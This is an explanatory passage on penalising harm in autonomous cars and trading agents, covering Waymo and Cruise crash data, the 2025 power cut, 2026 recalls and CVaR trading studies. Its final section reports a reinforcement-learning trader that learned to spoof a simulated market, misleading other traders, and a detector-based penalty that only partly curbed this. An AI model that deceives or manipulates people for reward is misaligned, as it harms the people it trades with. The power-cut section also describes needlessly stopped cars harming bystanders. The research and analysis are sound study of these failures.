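A peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano and colleagues (2025) covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. According to Waymo's summary, there were 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists. The reduction seems smaller for minor crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that Kusano's team had earlier found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

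All these percentages depend on the human benchmark. Robotaxi companies have to report crashes to the US government, while human drivers often leave minor ones unreported. Uncorrected comparisons therefore make robotaxis look worse than they are, but correcting too much for unreported crashes makes them look too good. Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million miles that took this into account. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern driver-assistance systems, so newer equipment accounts for little of the gap.

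The benchmark is still an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is an easier standard than an alert, sober driver would be. It is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because it shows what happens if one replaces a typical driver.

Another weakness is that the rates rely on mileage supplied by the operator, though a large reduction would remain large even if that mileage were badly wrong. If Waymo had driven only half the miles it reports, its crash rate would double, and a 94% reduction would become 88%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids mileage by comparing the mix of crash types instead, but it does not measure crash rates.

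Rear-end collisions can make up a larger share of crashes for robotaxis than for human drivers even when robotaxis have fewer of them, so a high share isn't by itself evidence that robotaxis brake too much. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, of which 20 are rear-end collisions, and robotaxis have 20 over the same distance, of which 10 are rear-end collisions. The robotaxis have half as many rear-end collisions, but their rear-end share is 50% rather than 20% because they have only an eighth as many other crashes.

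Crash rates leave out problems such as blocked lanes, late passengers and ambulances stuck behind a stationary car, so a car that stops whenever it is unsure can have an excellent crash record and still cause them. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, had clashed with San Francisco over blocked roads and interference with emergency crews before its best-known accident, in 2023.

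### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that Waymo cars stopped mid-trip and that videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, and they got through dark signals more than 7,000 times that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that a choice was safe, and during the power cut they sent so many at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they had worked during smaller power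 cuts.

A small overload is enough to turn a short wait into a long one. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. If 8 arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If 12 arrive, the backlog grows by 2 a minute, and after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait 12 minutes. (These numbers are hypothetical, since Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or the length of the waits.)

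Asking for help is sensible for one car at a dark junction, where a short stop delays a few people and a mistake could injure someone. But a power cut puts hundreds of cars in that position at once, and each stationary car makes it harder for the others to leave. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggested that staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

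Needless stops are a problem for any harm penalty calculated for one car at a time. If the designer measures harm against a default of stopping, the stop counts as harmless. The total omits the harm to people it delays and the extra harm when a whole fleet stops together.

Waymo eventually suspended the service and instructed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. Afterwards it began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and said it was revising the confirmation checks and its emergency procedures. This move towards more assertive driving relies on better information rather than a lower weight on collisions, because data on power cuts reduces a car's uncertainty about why a signal is dark.

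### The freezing robot problem

A car can also stop because its planning software rejects every way forward. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010).

Suppose a delivery robot 0.6 m wide meets two people in a corridor 4 m wide, one walking 1 m from the left wall and the other 1 m from the right. The robot predicts where each will be, with an error whose standard deviation grows by 0.3 m every second, and it avoids anywhere within two standard deviations of either person. One second ahead, the two forbidden zones leave a gap of 0.8 m in the middle, and the robot fits. Two seconds ahead, each zone is 2.4 m wide and together they cover the corridor. If the robot needs two seconds to reach the people, it finds no safe path and stops, although there is visibly room.

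Trautman and Krause argue that better prediction isn't enough to keep a robot from freezing. Suppose the robot can predict exactly where everyone will walk, and a row of people is coming towards it with gaps of 0.5 m, too narrow for it to fit through. A person in the same position would keep walking, and the others would step aside a little. The robot freezes because it treats their paths as fixed, when the paths depend partly on what it does.

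Their solution is to predict everyone's path together, including the robot's own:

$$P(\text{all paths}) \;\propto\; \prod_i P_i(\text{path}_i)\; \prod_{i<j} \psi(\text{path}_i, \text{path}_j)$$

The first product scores how natural each person's path would be if they were alone. The factor ψ is near zero when two paths would bring people too close together and near one otherwise. A set of paths in which two people each move 10 cm aside and the robot passes between them can score well, because nobody strays far from their natural path and nobody collides. The robot looks for the most likely set and follows its own path in that set.

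In tests on recordings of pedestrians around a building entrance, this planner did about as well as the real pedestrians or better. The recorded pedestrians couldn't respond to a robot, so the tests don't show that people would make room for one. The method also carries a risk, because a robot that expects people to step aside will sometimes meet someone who hasn't seen it or can't move quickly, and it needs to detect this in time to stop.

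The same mechanism probably explains why some cautious driving programs get stuck. The fixed run-time filter that left a simulated car stranded on 86% of ordinary trips assumed that other vehicles would hold their speed, so it never allowed for one slowing to let the car in. Lu and colleagues trained on recorded traffic, which has a related limitation because a replayed driver never gives way to the learner. They note that a program trained only on rewards may struggle to make progress where people normally coordinate with one another.

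Waymo attributes the stops during the power cut, by contrast, to the wait for human confirmation, not to a planner that found every path unsafe. It doesn't say what triggered the requests for confirmation. Some may have come from confusion about who would go next, since drivers at a four-way stop have to read one another's intentions.

### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car hit and injured a pedestrian in San Francisco, then injured her again while carrying out a safety manoeuvre. The most detailed account is an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) released with its lawyers' investigation.

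The woman was crossing against the signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car struck her at about 19 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

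Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to keep a damaged car from causing another crash or blocking the road. The software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on what the car had hit, where it was hit and how severe the impact seemed. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg. The software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front, classified the collision as a side impact, and chose to pull over.

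The car was already in the outermost lane, where it should have finished pulling over, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept looking for somewhere to stop. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the cameras throughout. The car stopped only because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a mechanical fault. Koopman notes that it could otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

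Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known an impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on. It found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software misidentified the collision, then responded as its designers had specified for the type of collision it had identified.

Staying put would have been the better rule. If p is the chance that someone is under the car, D the harm of driving on if so, and S the harm of staying stopped in the road, then pulling over has an expected harm of pD and is better only if p is below S/D. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as staying stopped in the lane, the car should stay where it is whenever p exceeds 0.1%. After an impact with a pedestrian whose position the software had lost, p was surely much higher than that. The software acted on the most likely type of collision and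 ignored a less likely one with far worse consequences.

Engineers call the intended end state of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the name is misleading, because the industry standard that defines it requires only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk. He argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before it moved again. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

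This is almost the reverse of the lesson from the power cut, where cars did harm by waiting for staff. After a collision with a pedestrian, a short wait delays some traffic but can prevent a terrible injury, and very few cars will need help at the same time. The wait at a dark junction during a large power cut is longer, affects more people and usually prevents nothing.

Investigators disagree more about the seconds before the impact. Exponent says that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman stresses Exponent's calculation that the car would have missed her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane, instead of 0.25 seconds before. He also criticises the car for speeding up while she was still crossing its lane. It did so because a learned model predicted that she would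 be clear by the time it arrived.

She did leave the lane in time, as predicted. But the software compared her predicted path and the Nissan's only with the robotaxi's own path, not with each other. It therefore missed the possibility that the Nissan would hit her, even though the two predicted paths were consistent with a collision. Modelling how road users affect one another can thus reveal dangers as well as help a robot move through a crowd.

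California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because the company hadn't told officials clearly about the dragging, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet across the country two days later. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the little over 5 million miles Cruise had driven was between 5% and 39%. Cruise did not estimate in the report how much more often the updated cars would block a lane.

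### Recalls in 2026

Since the power cut, the main complaints to regulators about Waymo have been about cars that kept going when they should have stopped. The company had already announced a recall in December 2025 over cars that passed stopped school buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases, including one where a student was still in the road. Waymo said nobody had been injured, so none of these cases would appear in its injury statistics, although each one put children at risk.

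The fix may not have worked. In November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes the defect as a car slowing or stopping for the bus and then passing it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

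Slowing down was also not enough on flooded roads. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reported that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 because they might slow down for standing water on faster roads without stopping. An empty car had driven onto a flooded road in Texas the month before. Waymo responded by tightening its weather restrictions and changing its maps.

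Errors in freeway construction zones proved harder to fix. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) covers a June recall of 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents in which cars drove onto closed freeway sections. Waymo had restricted freeway driving in May while it worked on the problem. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after further incidents, and the company stopped using freeways across the US.

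Waymo issued two more recalls that month, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, where Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. The other concerned junctions where an officer directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo finished the junction update on 6 November but was still working on the freeway one. Until the freeway update is ready, passengers whose quickest route uses a freeway will have to take a slower route.

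## Trading with a penalty on the trader's own losses

A trading program can lose its owner's money quickly, so designers often include the risk of loss in its objective. Harm here means losses to the owner, not to other traders. Profit and harm are easier to compare than in driving because both are measured in money. One case can be solved exactly without learning. The other evidence comes from learned trading programs that researchers tested on simulated or past prices.

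### Selling a block of shares

An investor who sells a large block of shares at once pushes the price down. Selling slowly avoids this, but the price may fall before the investor has sold them all. *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) works out the best compromise for a simple model of trading costs.

A version with two periods shows how it works. The investor has X shares and sells x of them in the first period and X − x in the second. Each sale costs k times its square, because a larger sale gets a worse price on every share. Between the two sales the price moves at random, with an average change of zero and a variance of s². (This version leaves out any lasting effect of the first sale on the price.) The expected cost and the variance of the proceeds are

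$$E = kx^2 + k(X-x)^2, \qquad V = s^2(X-x)^2$$

and the investor minimises E + βV, where β is the variance weight. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

$$kx = (k+\beta s^2)(X-x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = X\,\frac{k+\beta s^2}{2k+\beta s^2}$$

If β = 0, the investor ignores risk and sells half the shares each time. If k, s² and β all equal 1, the investor sells two thirds first, which raises the expected cost by 11% and cuts the variance by 56%.

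| Sold in the first period | β (k = s² = 1) | Change in expected cost | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | – | – |
| 55% | 0.22 | +1% | −19% |
| 67% | 1 | +11% | −56% |
| 80% | 3 | +36% | −84% |
| 100% | no finite value | +100% | −100% |

As with the drug dose, the first reduction in risk costs almost nothing and the last costs a great deal. Penalising variance made Alice's assistant choose badly, but it does little damage here. The price is as likely to rise as to fall by any given amount, so reducing the variance also reduces the large losses.

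The choice of risk measure still matters. Almgren and Chriss also consider value at risk, the loss that the investor exceeds only in a given share of cases. If price changes follow a bell curve, both value at risk and CVaR add a multiple of the standard deviation, rather than the variance, to the expected cost. The standard deviation grows in proportion to order size, while the trading cost grows with the square of order size, so risk dominates for small orders. With k = s = 1 and α = 0.2, an investor using CVaR sells 85% of a 1-unit order in the first period but only 53.5% of a 10-unit order. Under the variance penalty, the split is the same for any order size.

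That split depends only on the ratio βs²/k. With many short periods, a similar ratio determines how quickly the investor should sell, according to *A reinforcement learning extension to the Almgren-Chriss model for optimal trade execution* (2014). When that ratio is higher, the investor should sell a larger share at the start.

The exact solution requires knowing k and s², and assumes that nothing in the market helps predict the next price change. In practice, costs and volatility vary from day to day, and traders believe they can predict some price changes. A learned trader can respond to current conditions, but it has to estimate its risk from data.

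### A gas trader and its reward

In *Risk-Averse Policies for Natural Gas Futures Trading Using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Hêche, Barakat and colleagues (2025) trained programs to trade natural gas futures, which are contracts to buy or sell gas at a set price on a later date. They used daily data from the main European gas market from 2017 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

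The data has 1,141 features for each trading day, including past prices, the weather in European cities and gas storage levels. Hêche and colleagues compressed these to 75 numbers. The agent observes the last ten days and its current position, then buys or sells up to three contracts. It can hold up to ten contracts that gain when the price rises, or up to ten that gain when it falls. Each run lasts five trading days and starts with no contracts.

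The reward is the agent's position times the next day's price change, divided by the standard deviation of the ten latest changes. Hêche and colleagues found that this division didn't encourage caution, as their learned traders generally took as much risk as a program that ignored volatility during training. Rewarding plain profit gave poor results, so the researchers think the division helped mainly by keeping rewards on a similar scale in calm and volatile markets.

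This scaling also obscures the size of an extreme loss, because the ten changes include the new one. If the price is flat for nine days and then jumps, the reward or penalty is about 3.2 points per contract whether the jump is €10 or €100, since a bigger jump raises the standard deviation in proportion. An agent that tries to avoid its worst rewards may therefore not be avoiding its largest losses in euros.

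### Critics that learn the whole spread of returns

A critic is the part of a learning program that predicts the return from each action. An ordinary critic predicts only the average return, but a distributional critic predicts how likely each possible return is, so the agent can choose actions by CVaR instead of by the average.

Suppose buying a contract has ten equally likely returns: −12, −8, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 12. The average is 2, so an ordinary agent buys. The worst fifth averages −10, so an agent with α = 0.2 does nothing and scores zero. An agent would buy only if its α were above about 0.81, so even an α that looks mild can stop an agent from trading when doing nothing is an option.

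Hêche and colleagues compared three distributional methods:

- C51 fixes 51 possible returns in advance and learns the probability of each. After each step, it takes the predicted returns for the next situation, discounts them, adds the reward just received and divides the probabilities among the nearest fixed values. Any return below the lowest value counts as that value, so C51 can't represent a loss worse than the designer allowed for.
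- QR-DQN fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. With ten levels, for example, each would stand for a tenth of outcomes. To learn the level that only 10% of returns fall below, training penalises a guess that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low. CVaR is then the average of the lowest levels.
- IQN takes the probability level as an input, so a single network can predict the return at any level. To make the agent cautious, the designer averages its predictions at random levels between 0 and α.

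The baselines were Extra-Trees and four versions of DQN. DQN is a standard method whose critic predicts only averages. Extra-Trees is a set of decision trees that forecasts whether the price will rise or fall, and it came from Predictive Layer, the company that supplied the data.

### Profit and risk at each level of caution

Hêche and colleagues ran four experiments, each with its own training period and a test window of 90 calendar days. Profit is the number of contracts held times the daily price change in euros per megawatt-hour, summed over the window, with no trading costs.

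The risk measure is the number of volatile days on which an agent held at least seven contracts, long or short, as a percentage of the number for the riskiest possible policy. The table gives averages over the four windows.

| α | C51 profit | C51 risk | QR-DQN profit | QR-DQN risk | IQN profit | IQN risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average return) | 882 | 42.8% | 681 | 50.1% | 666 | 60.7% |
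| 0.9 | 596 | 36.0% | 752 | 57.3% | 757 | 58.3% |
| 0.7 | 777 | 31.6% | 873 | 66.8% | 684 | 44.8% |
| 0.5 | 398 | 22.3% | 688 | 66.8% | 357 | 31.8% |
| 0.3 | 242 | 34.6% | 934 | 60.4% | 266 | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | 143 | 13.9% | 671 | 64.1% | 209 | 21.4% |

The best classical method, plain DQN, averaged a profit of 664 with a risk of 41.4%. C51 earned over 32% more, but this version maximised the average return and ignored CVaR. Without CVaR, QR-DQN and IQN did little better than DQN.

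Even C51's advantage over DQN is uncertain. C51 did better in the first and fourth windows and worse in the second and third. Its average advantage is 218, with a standard error of about 245, so four windows aren't enough to show which is better.

IQN offered the widest range of caution. At α = 0.7 it took 26% less risk than the version without CVaR and earned slightly more. At α = 0.3 it took 79% less risk but earned 60% less. C51's risk generally fell as α fell, but was higher at 0.3 than at 0.5 or 0.7. QR-DQN was unpredictable. All five of its CVaR versions took more risk than the version without CVaR, and the one with α = 0.3 had the highest profit in the study.

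Some of the difference between the first row and the others may not be due to caution, because Hêche and colleagues used different network layouts and training settings for the CVaR versions. They tuned these at α = 0.7 and reused them at the other levels, so comparisons among the CVaR versions are less affected.

The averages also don't show how much the behavior of IQN with α = 0.1 varied between windows. In three of the four windows, it had a profit of exactly zero and no risky days, so it apparently didn't trade. In the remaining window, it reached 86% of the maximum risk, more than any other version of IQN. Setting α to 0.1 would therefore not have given an owner steady, careful trading.

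Low measured risk did not prevent losses either. C51 with α = 0.1 had a risk of only 3% in the fourth window but lost 470, the largest loss of any agent in any window. The risk measure ignores positions of six contracts or fewer, however volatile the market. It measures exposure, but an owner who wants to limit harm also needs to know the size of the worst losses.

The measure is also based on few days. The published percentages are consistent with totals of 28, 15, 40 and 31 qualifying days in the four windows, so a single day changes an agent's score in the second window by almost 7 percentage points. This may explain some of the irregularities, including the jump in C51's risk at α = 0.3.

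### The whole week or one day at a time

The results may also be irregular because these agents apply CVaR afresh every time they choose an action. They evaluate each action by the worst share of returns from that point onwards, whatever has happened so far. This differs from maximising the CVaR of the total return.

Suppose a trader can accept one bet a day from Monday to Friday. Each bet wins €1 four times out of five and loses €1 otherwise. If the trader accepts every bet, the average gain is €3 a week, and even the worst fifth of weeks (α = 0.2) gain €0.35 on average. Betting every day is therefore better than never betting when judged over the whole week.

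A stepwise trader never bets. On Friday, the worst fifth of outcomes is a loss of €1, so the trader declines. On Thursday, it expects to decline Friday's bet, so it considers Thursday's bet alone and declines that for the same reason. The same reasoning applies on every earlier day.

A related objective, nested CVaR, assumes outcomes from the worst share, α, at every step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out that this compounds the risk of poor outcomes. With α = 0.2 and five independent days, the objective assumes a week in which every day falls in the worst fifth, which happens about once in 3,125 weeks. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Lim and Malik that the stepwise methods common in distributional learning do not find the best policy for either the total return or the nested objective.

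An agent that maximises the CVaR of its total return adjusts its caution according to its past gains and losses. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) gives an example in which the objective puts 70% of its weight on the average of the worst 40% of returns and 30% on the average of the worst 80%. For the first part, the agent should consider the worst 25% of future returns after the better of two possible first steps, and the worst 50% after the worse one. The second part shifts in the same direction. The agent therefore becomes more careful after good luck and less careful after bad luck, which might alarm an owner who expects a losing trader to cut back.

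*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) compared the two approaches in a simulated market where the price tends to return to a long-run average. The agent buys and sells to profit from these swings, pays trading costs and incurs a penalty for anything it still holds at the end. With α = 0.2, the total and stepwise versions had similar results in the worst fifth of runs, but the total version had a higher average return. The two used different learning algorithms, which could explain some of the gap. In another comparison, which used one algorithm for both versions but a different risk measure, the stepwise version was again more conservative and earned less on average.

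*Beyond CVaR* has figures for the same kind of market. Here, the return is the trader's profit after costs.

| Objective | Average return | Average of worst half | Average of worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1.40 | −0.24 | −1.76 |
| Total CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.28 | −0.41 |
| Stepwise CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.14 | −0.36 |
| Total CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.24 | −0.27 |
| Stepwise CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
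| Half average return, half total CVaR at α = 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.26 | −0.68 |

At α = 0.2, the stepwise agent earned 38% less than the total-CVaR agent and lost slightly less in its worst fifth of runs. In principle, no agent should beat the best total-CVaR policy on that second measure, so training must have fallen short of the optimum. At α = 0.5, the stepwise agent did not earn less, but it did worse on the average of its worst half of runs, which it was supposed to maximise.

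Giving half the weight to the average return may be a practical compromise. In the last row, it kept 79% of the ordinary agent's profit and removed 61% of its loss in the worst fifth of runs. An agent that maximises CVaR alone is not rewarded for gains in good runs.

Moghimi and Ku also tested such mixtures on real prices. Their programs divided money between US shares, gold and cash, and each trade cost 0.25%. The data ran from 2005 to 2024, with the last fifth held out for testing. The ordinary learner scored 100 for normalised average return, and its largest fall from a peak was 24%. A version with 80% of its weight on the worst fifth of three-month periods scored 85, and its largest fall was 15%. A version with all its weight on those periods scored 87, but its largest fall was again 24%, and its results in the worst fifth varied widely between training runs.

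### Bitcoin with a limited amount of training

To learn CVaR, an agent also has to find where the worst outcomes begin. Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, study how to do this with a fixed amount of training. Their method, which uses nested CVaR, keeps a running estimate y of the threshold for each situation and action. For a loss x above the threshold, the target that the agent learns from is

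$$y + \frac{x-y}{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.2 this equals 5x − 4y, so if y is too low by 1, the target is too high by 4. With α = 0.05, it would be too high by 19. Greater caution therefore makes learning more sensitive to errors in the threshold. The threshold also keeps changing, because it depends on predictions the agent is still revising. (Wu and colleagues define α the other way round, so their 0.6 means the worst 40% of outcomes.)

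Their remedy changes the training procedure but not the objective. The program adjusts the threshold in large steps at first, then in smaller ones as it gains experience of each situation and action. It tries all actions evenly for the first 60% of training, then concentrates on those that look best. With 856,000 training samples, these and other changes reduced the average error in the program's predictions by about 85%.

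Wu and colleagues tested the result on daily Bitcoin prices. The agent distinguishes only 27 situations, based on market sentiment, the recent change in sentiment and the latest price change. It bets 20%, 60% or 100% of its money on the price rising or falling. The data run from February 2018 to June 2026, and the researchers trained the agent on the first 70% and tested it on the last 918 days.

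| Policy | Total gain | Annual volatility | Largest fall from a peak | Average loss, worst 40% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, adaptive training | 23.6% | 9.6% | 6.5% | 0.41% |
| CVaR, fixed training settings | 19.2% | 14.5% | 17.8% | 0.50% |
| Always 20% on a rise | 11.3% | 9.6% | 12.6% | 0.42% |
| Buy and hold | 35.4% | 47.9% | 52.2% | 2.10% |

The adaptive agent gained a third less than buying and holding, and its largest fall from a peak was about an eighth as big. Most of this safety probably came from making small bets. The agent's volatility was almost the same as that of a policy that always bets 20% on a rise, and this volatility didn't vary across 20 training runs, which suggests that the agent always chose the smallest bet available. An owner could get the same low volatility without any learning by putting 20% of the money in Bitcoin and leaving it there.

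Any benefit from learning must then come from choosing the direction of the bet, and the evidence for that is weaker. The agent's annualized Sharpe ratio (average gain divided by volatility) was 0.93, against 0.49 for buying and holding. A Sharpe ratio measured over two and a half years has a standard error of about 0.63. The 20 training runs don't reduce this uncertainty, because they all used the same market data.

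### How far to trust a back-test

A back-test runs a trading program on past prices. It costs much less than live trading and puts no money at risk, but a cautious objective worsens some of the usual weaknesses of back-testing.

One problem is that the data contains few extreme losses. The gas data covers about 300 trading weeks, so the worst tenth is at most 30 weeks, before any are set aside for testing. Moghimi and Ku's training data covers about 64 separate three-month periods, so the worst fifth is about 13 periods. They note that estimates of the bad tail are less accurate because they rest on fewer samples. Lowering α makes the agent focus on rarer losses and leaves it fewer examples to learn from.

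A few large price moves can also decide the profit. Extra-Trees predicted the direction of the gas price correctly less than half the time in three of the four windows, yet it made money in all four. Hêche and colleagues explain that correct forecasts matter more for large moves than for small ones. When a few large moves decide the profit, it is hard to tell whether the program was skilful or lucky.

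The spread of daily gas price changes differed markedly between the four test windows, and a different program had the highest profit in each. Nearly every program did poorly in at least one window. Because markets change, an α that gave a suitable level of risk in one year may give a very different level in the next.

Trading costs were zero in the gas study, but that probably doesn't explain C51's profit. The agent can trade three contracts a day and starts each week with none, so it can buy or sell at most about 25 contracts a week, counting the sale of whatever it holds at the end. That is about 300 per window, so costs would have to reach almost €3 per megawatt-hour on each contract to cancel an average profit of 882. The cautious versions earned much less, so smaller costs would cancel their profits.

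The Bitcoin result is more sensitive to trading costs. Wu and colleagues charged 0.05% per trade in testing, though not in training. Over the 918 days, the adaptive agent's trades added up to about 160 times the value of its portfolio, so these charges came to roughly 8% of that value. A cost of about 0.18% per trade would have cancelled the gain. Wu and colleagues also charged nothing for borrowing Bitcoin to bet on a fall in its price.

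Selecting the best of many back-tests makes results look better than they are. Over a test as long as the Bitcoin one, the best of 20 unrelated strategies with no skill would on average have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.2, higher than the adaptive agent's 0.93. Wu and colleagues limited this problem by evaluating their trained policies only once on the test data. Hêche and colleagues report results for 23 programs, so the highest profit among them is probably partly luck. They describe training and test periods for each experiment but no separate period for choosing settings, so the test results may have influenced those choices.

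None of these learned traders handled real money. In a live market, a large order moves the price against the trader, and k represents this cost in the share-selling problem. The gas back-test in effect sets k to zero. When k is zero and β is positive, the investor should, by the formula, sell every share at once, which is the most expensive way to sell a large block in a real market.

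## A trading agent penalised for misleading other traders

Limiting a trading agent's own losses does not protect the people it trades with. An agent that maximises CVaR would pursue a steady profit even if it came from deceiving them. Penalising the agent for other people's losses would also discourage honest profit, because over short periods one trader's gain is usually another's loss. The designer has to penalise only gains made by unacceptable means, which are hard to define in code.

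In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a neural network to recognise spoofing and used its output to penalise a trading agent. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before they execute, usually to create a false impression of supply or demand. Each order looks ordinary on its own, so a ban on particular actions would also block legitimate trading.

### How a profit-seeking agent came to spoof

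Byrd used an open-source market simulator with 1,010 background traders. A thousand of them compare the market price with their own private valuation. Spoofing misleads only the other ten, which are fast traders that predict price changes from the order book, the list of offers that nobody has yet accepted.

The agent used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action in each situation. It observed a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owned shares, and chose among six actions, including buying, selling and cancelling. Its reward was the profit on each completed trade, minus a small fee for every request to the exchange.

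A restricted version of the agent that couldn't cancel orders earned an average of $405 a day. With all six actions, the agent learned to spoof, although nothing in its reward specifically encouraged this, and earned between $23,644 and $120,997 a day, depending on the size of its orders. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) had already used reinforcement learning to study what encourages traders to spoof. Byrd asked whether an honest designer could produce a spoofer by accident. The result suggests so, though the six actions included everything that Byrd's hand-written spoofing rule needed, which made the strategy easier to find.

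### Turning a recogniser into a penalty

Public market data doesn't show which trader placed which order, so Byrd generated examples by running a spoofing program in the simulated market. This produced 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions, about 3% of them from spoofing. The recogniser gives each sequence a score Θ between 0 (honest) and 1 (spoofing). On sequences held back for testing, it missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 of about 505,000 honest ones.

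Byrd tried two ways of using the score. The first reduces the reward r for a profitable trade:

$$r' = r\,(1-\Theta)$$

Multiplying profit by a score between 0 and 1 can cancel the profit but can't turn it into a loss. Byrd's hand-written rules earned $517 a day honestly and $48,627 by spoofing. If the recogniser scored every spoof as either 0 or 1, it would have to catch about 99% of them for honest trading to earn the higher reward. At 98%, spoofing would still earn an average reward of about $970 a day. Subtracting a harm penalty instead could make spoofing score below zero, but the designer would have to choose the penalty's weight, λ.

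The second method changes the agent's choice of action. The agent normally picks actions at random, with higher probabilities for those with higher estimated values Q. Before each choice, the recogniser scores the agent's recent history with each possible action added, and the probabilities become

$$P(a) \propto e^{Q_a(1-\Theta_a)}$$

If two actions have values of 3 and 2, the agent would normally choose the first one 73% of the time. With a Θ of 0.9 for the first and 0 for the second, this falls to 15%. The method is like a run-time filter that discourages actions without blocking them. When Q is negative, however, multiplying by 1 − Θ brings the value closer to zero and makes a suspicious action more likely.

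### Profit, spoofing and other traders' losses

The table gives averages per simulated day. The last column combines Byrd's figures for the ten order-book traders.

| Agent | Average Θ | Agent's profit | Order-book traders' combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed rule | 0.000 | $517 | $13,000 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | $405 | $14,000 |
| Spoofing fixed rule | 0.842 | $48,627 | $1,445,000 |
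| Unguided learner | 0.755 | $61,764 | $7,024,000 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | $786,000 |
| Learner with changed action choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | $768,000 |

The guide cut the average spoofing score by 90% or more and the order-book traders' losses by 89%. The agent's profit fell by about two thirds, but it avoided the rare, catastrophic losses of the unguided learner. Byrd thinks those losses happened when other traders accepted the unguided learner's spoofing orders.

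The unguided profit in the table is for orders of 2,500 shares, which weren't the most profitable size. The guided agents earned over 80% less than the unguided profit at the best size.

Byrd concludes that the guided agents earned a high profit without learning to spoof, but the order-book traders' losses cast some doubt on this. Those traders lost more than 50 times as much to the guided agents as to the restricted learner, and over half as much as they lost to the rule written to spoof. The guided agents may have found a legitimate strategy that the restricted learner couldn't use, or misled other traders in ways that the recogniser missed. Average Θ can't distinguish between these explanations, because the recogniser that guided the agents also graded them.

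Nearly all the money the order-book traders lost went to bystanders, the thousand traders who use private valuations. The unguided agent kept less than 1% of it. A spoofer's profit can therefore be much smaller than the losses of the traders it misleads.

### What the method depends on

A recogniser needs examples of the harm, and all of Byrd's came from variations on one hand-written strategy. Byrd acknowledges that the guide can inhibit only behaviour it recognises. Researchers who study real examples have generally needed private data from exchanges, brokers or regulators.

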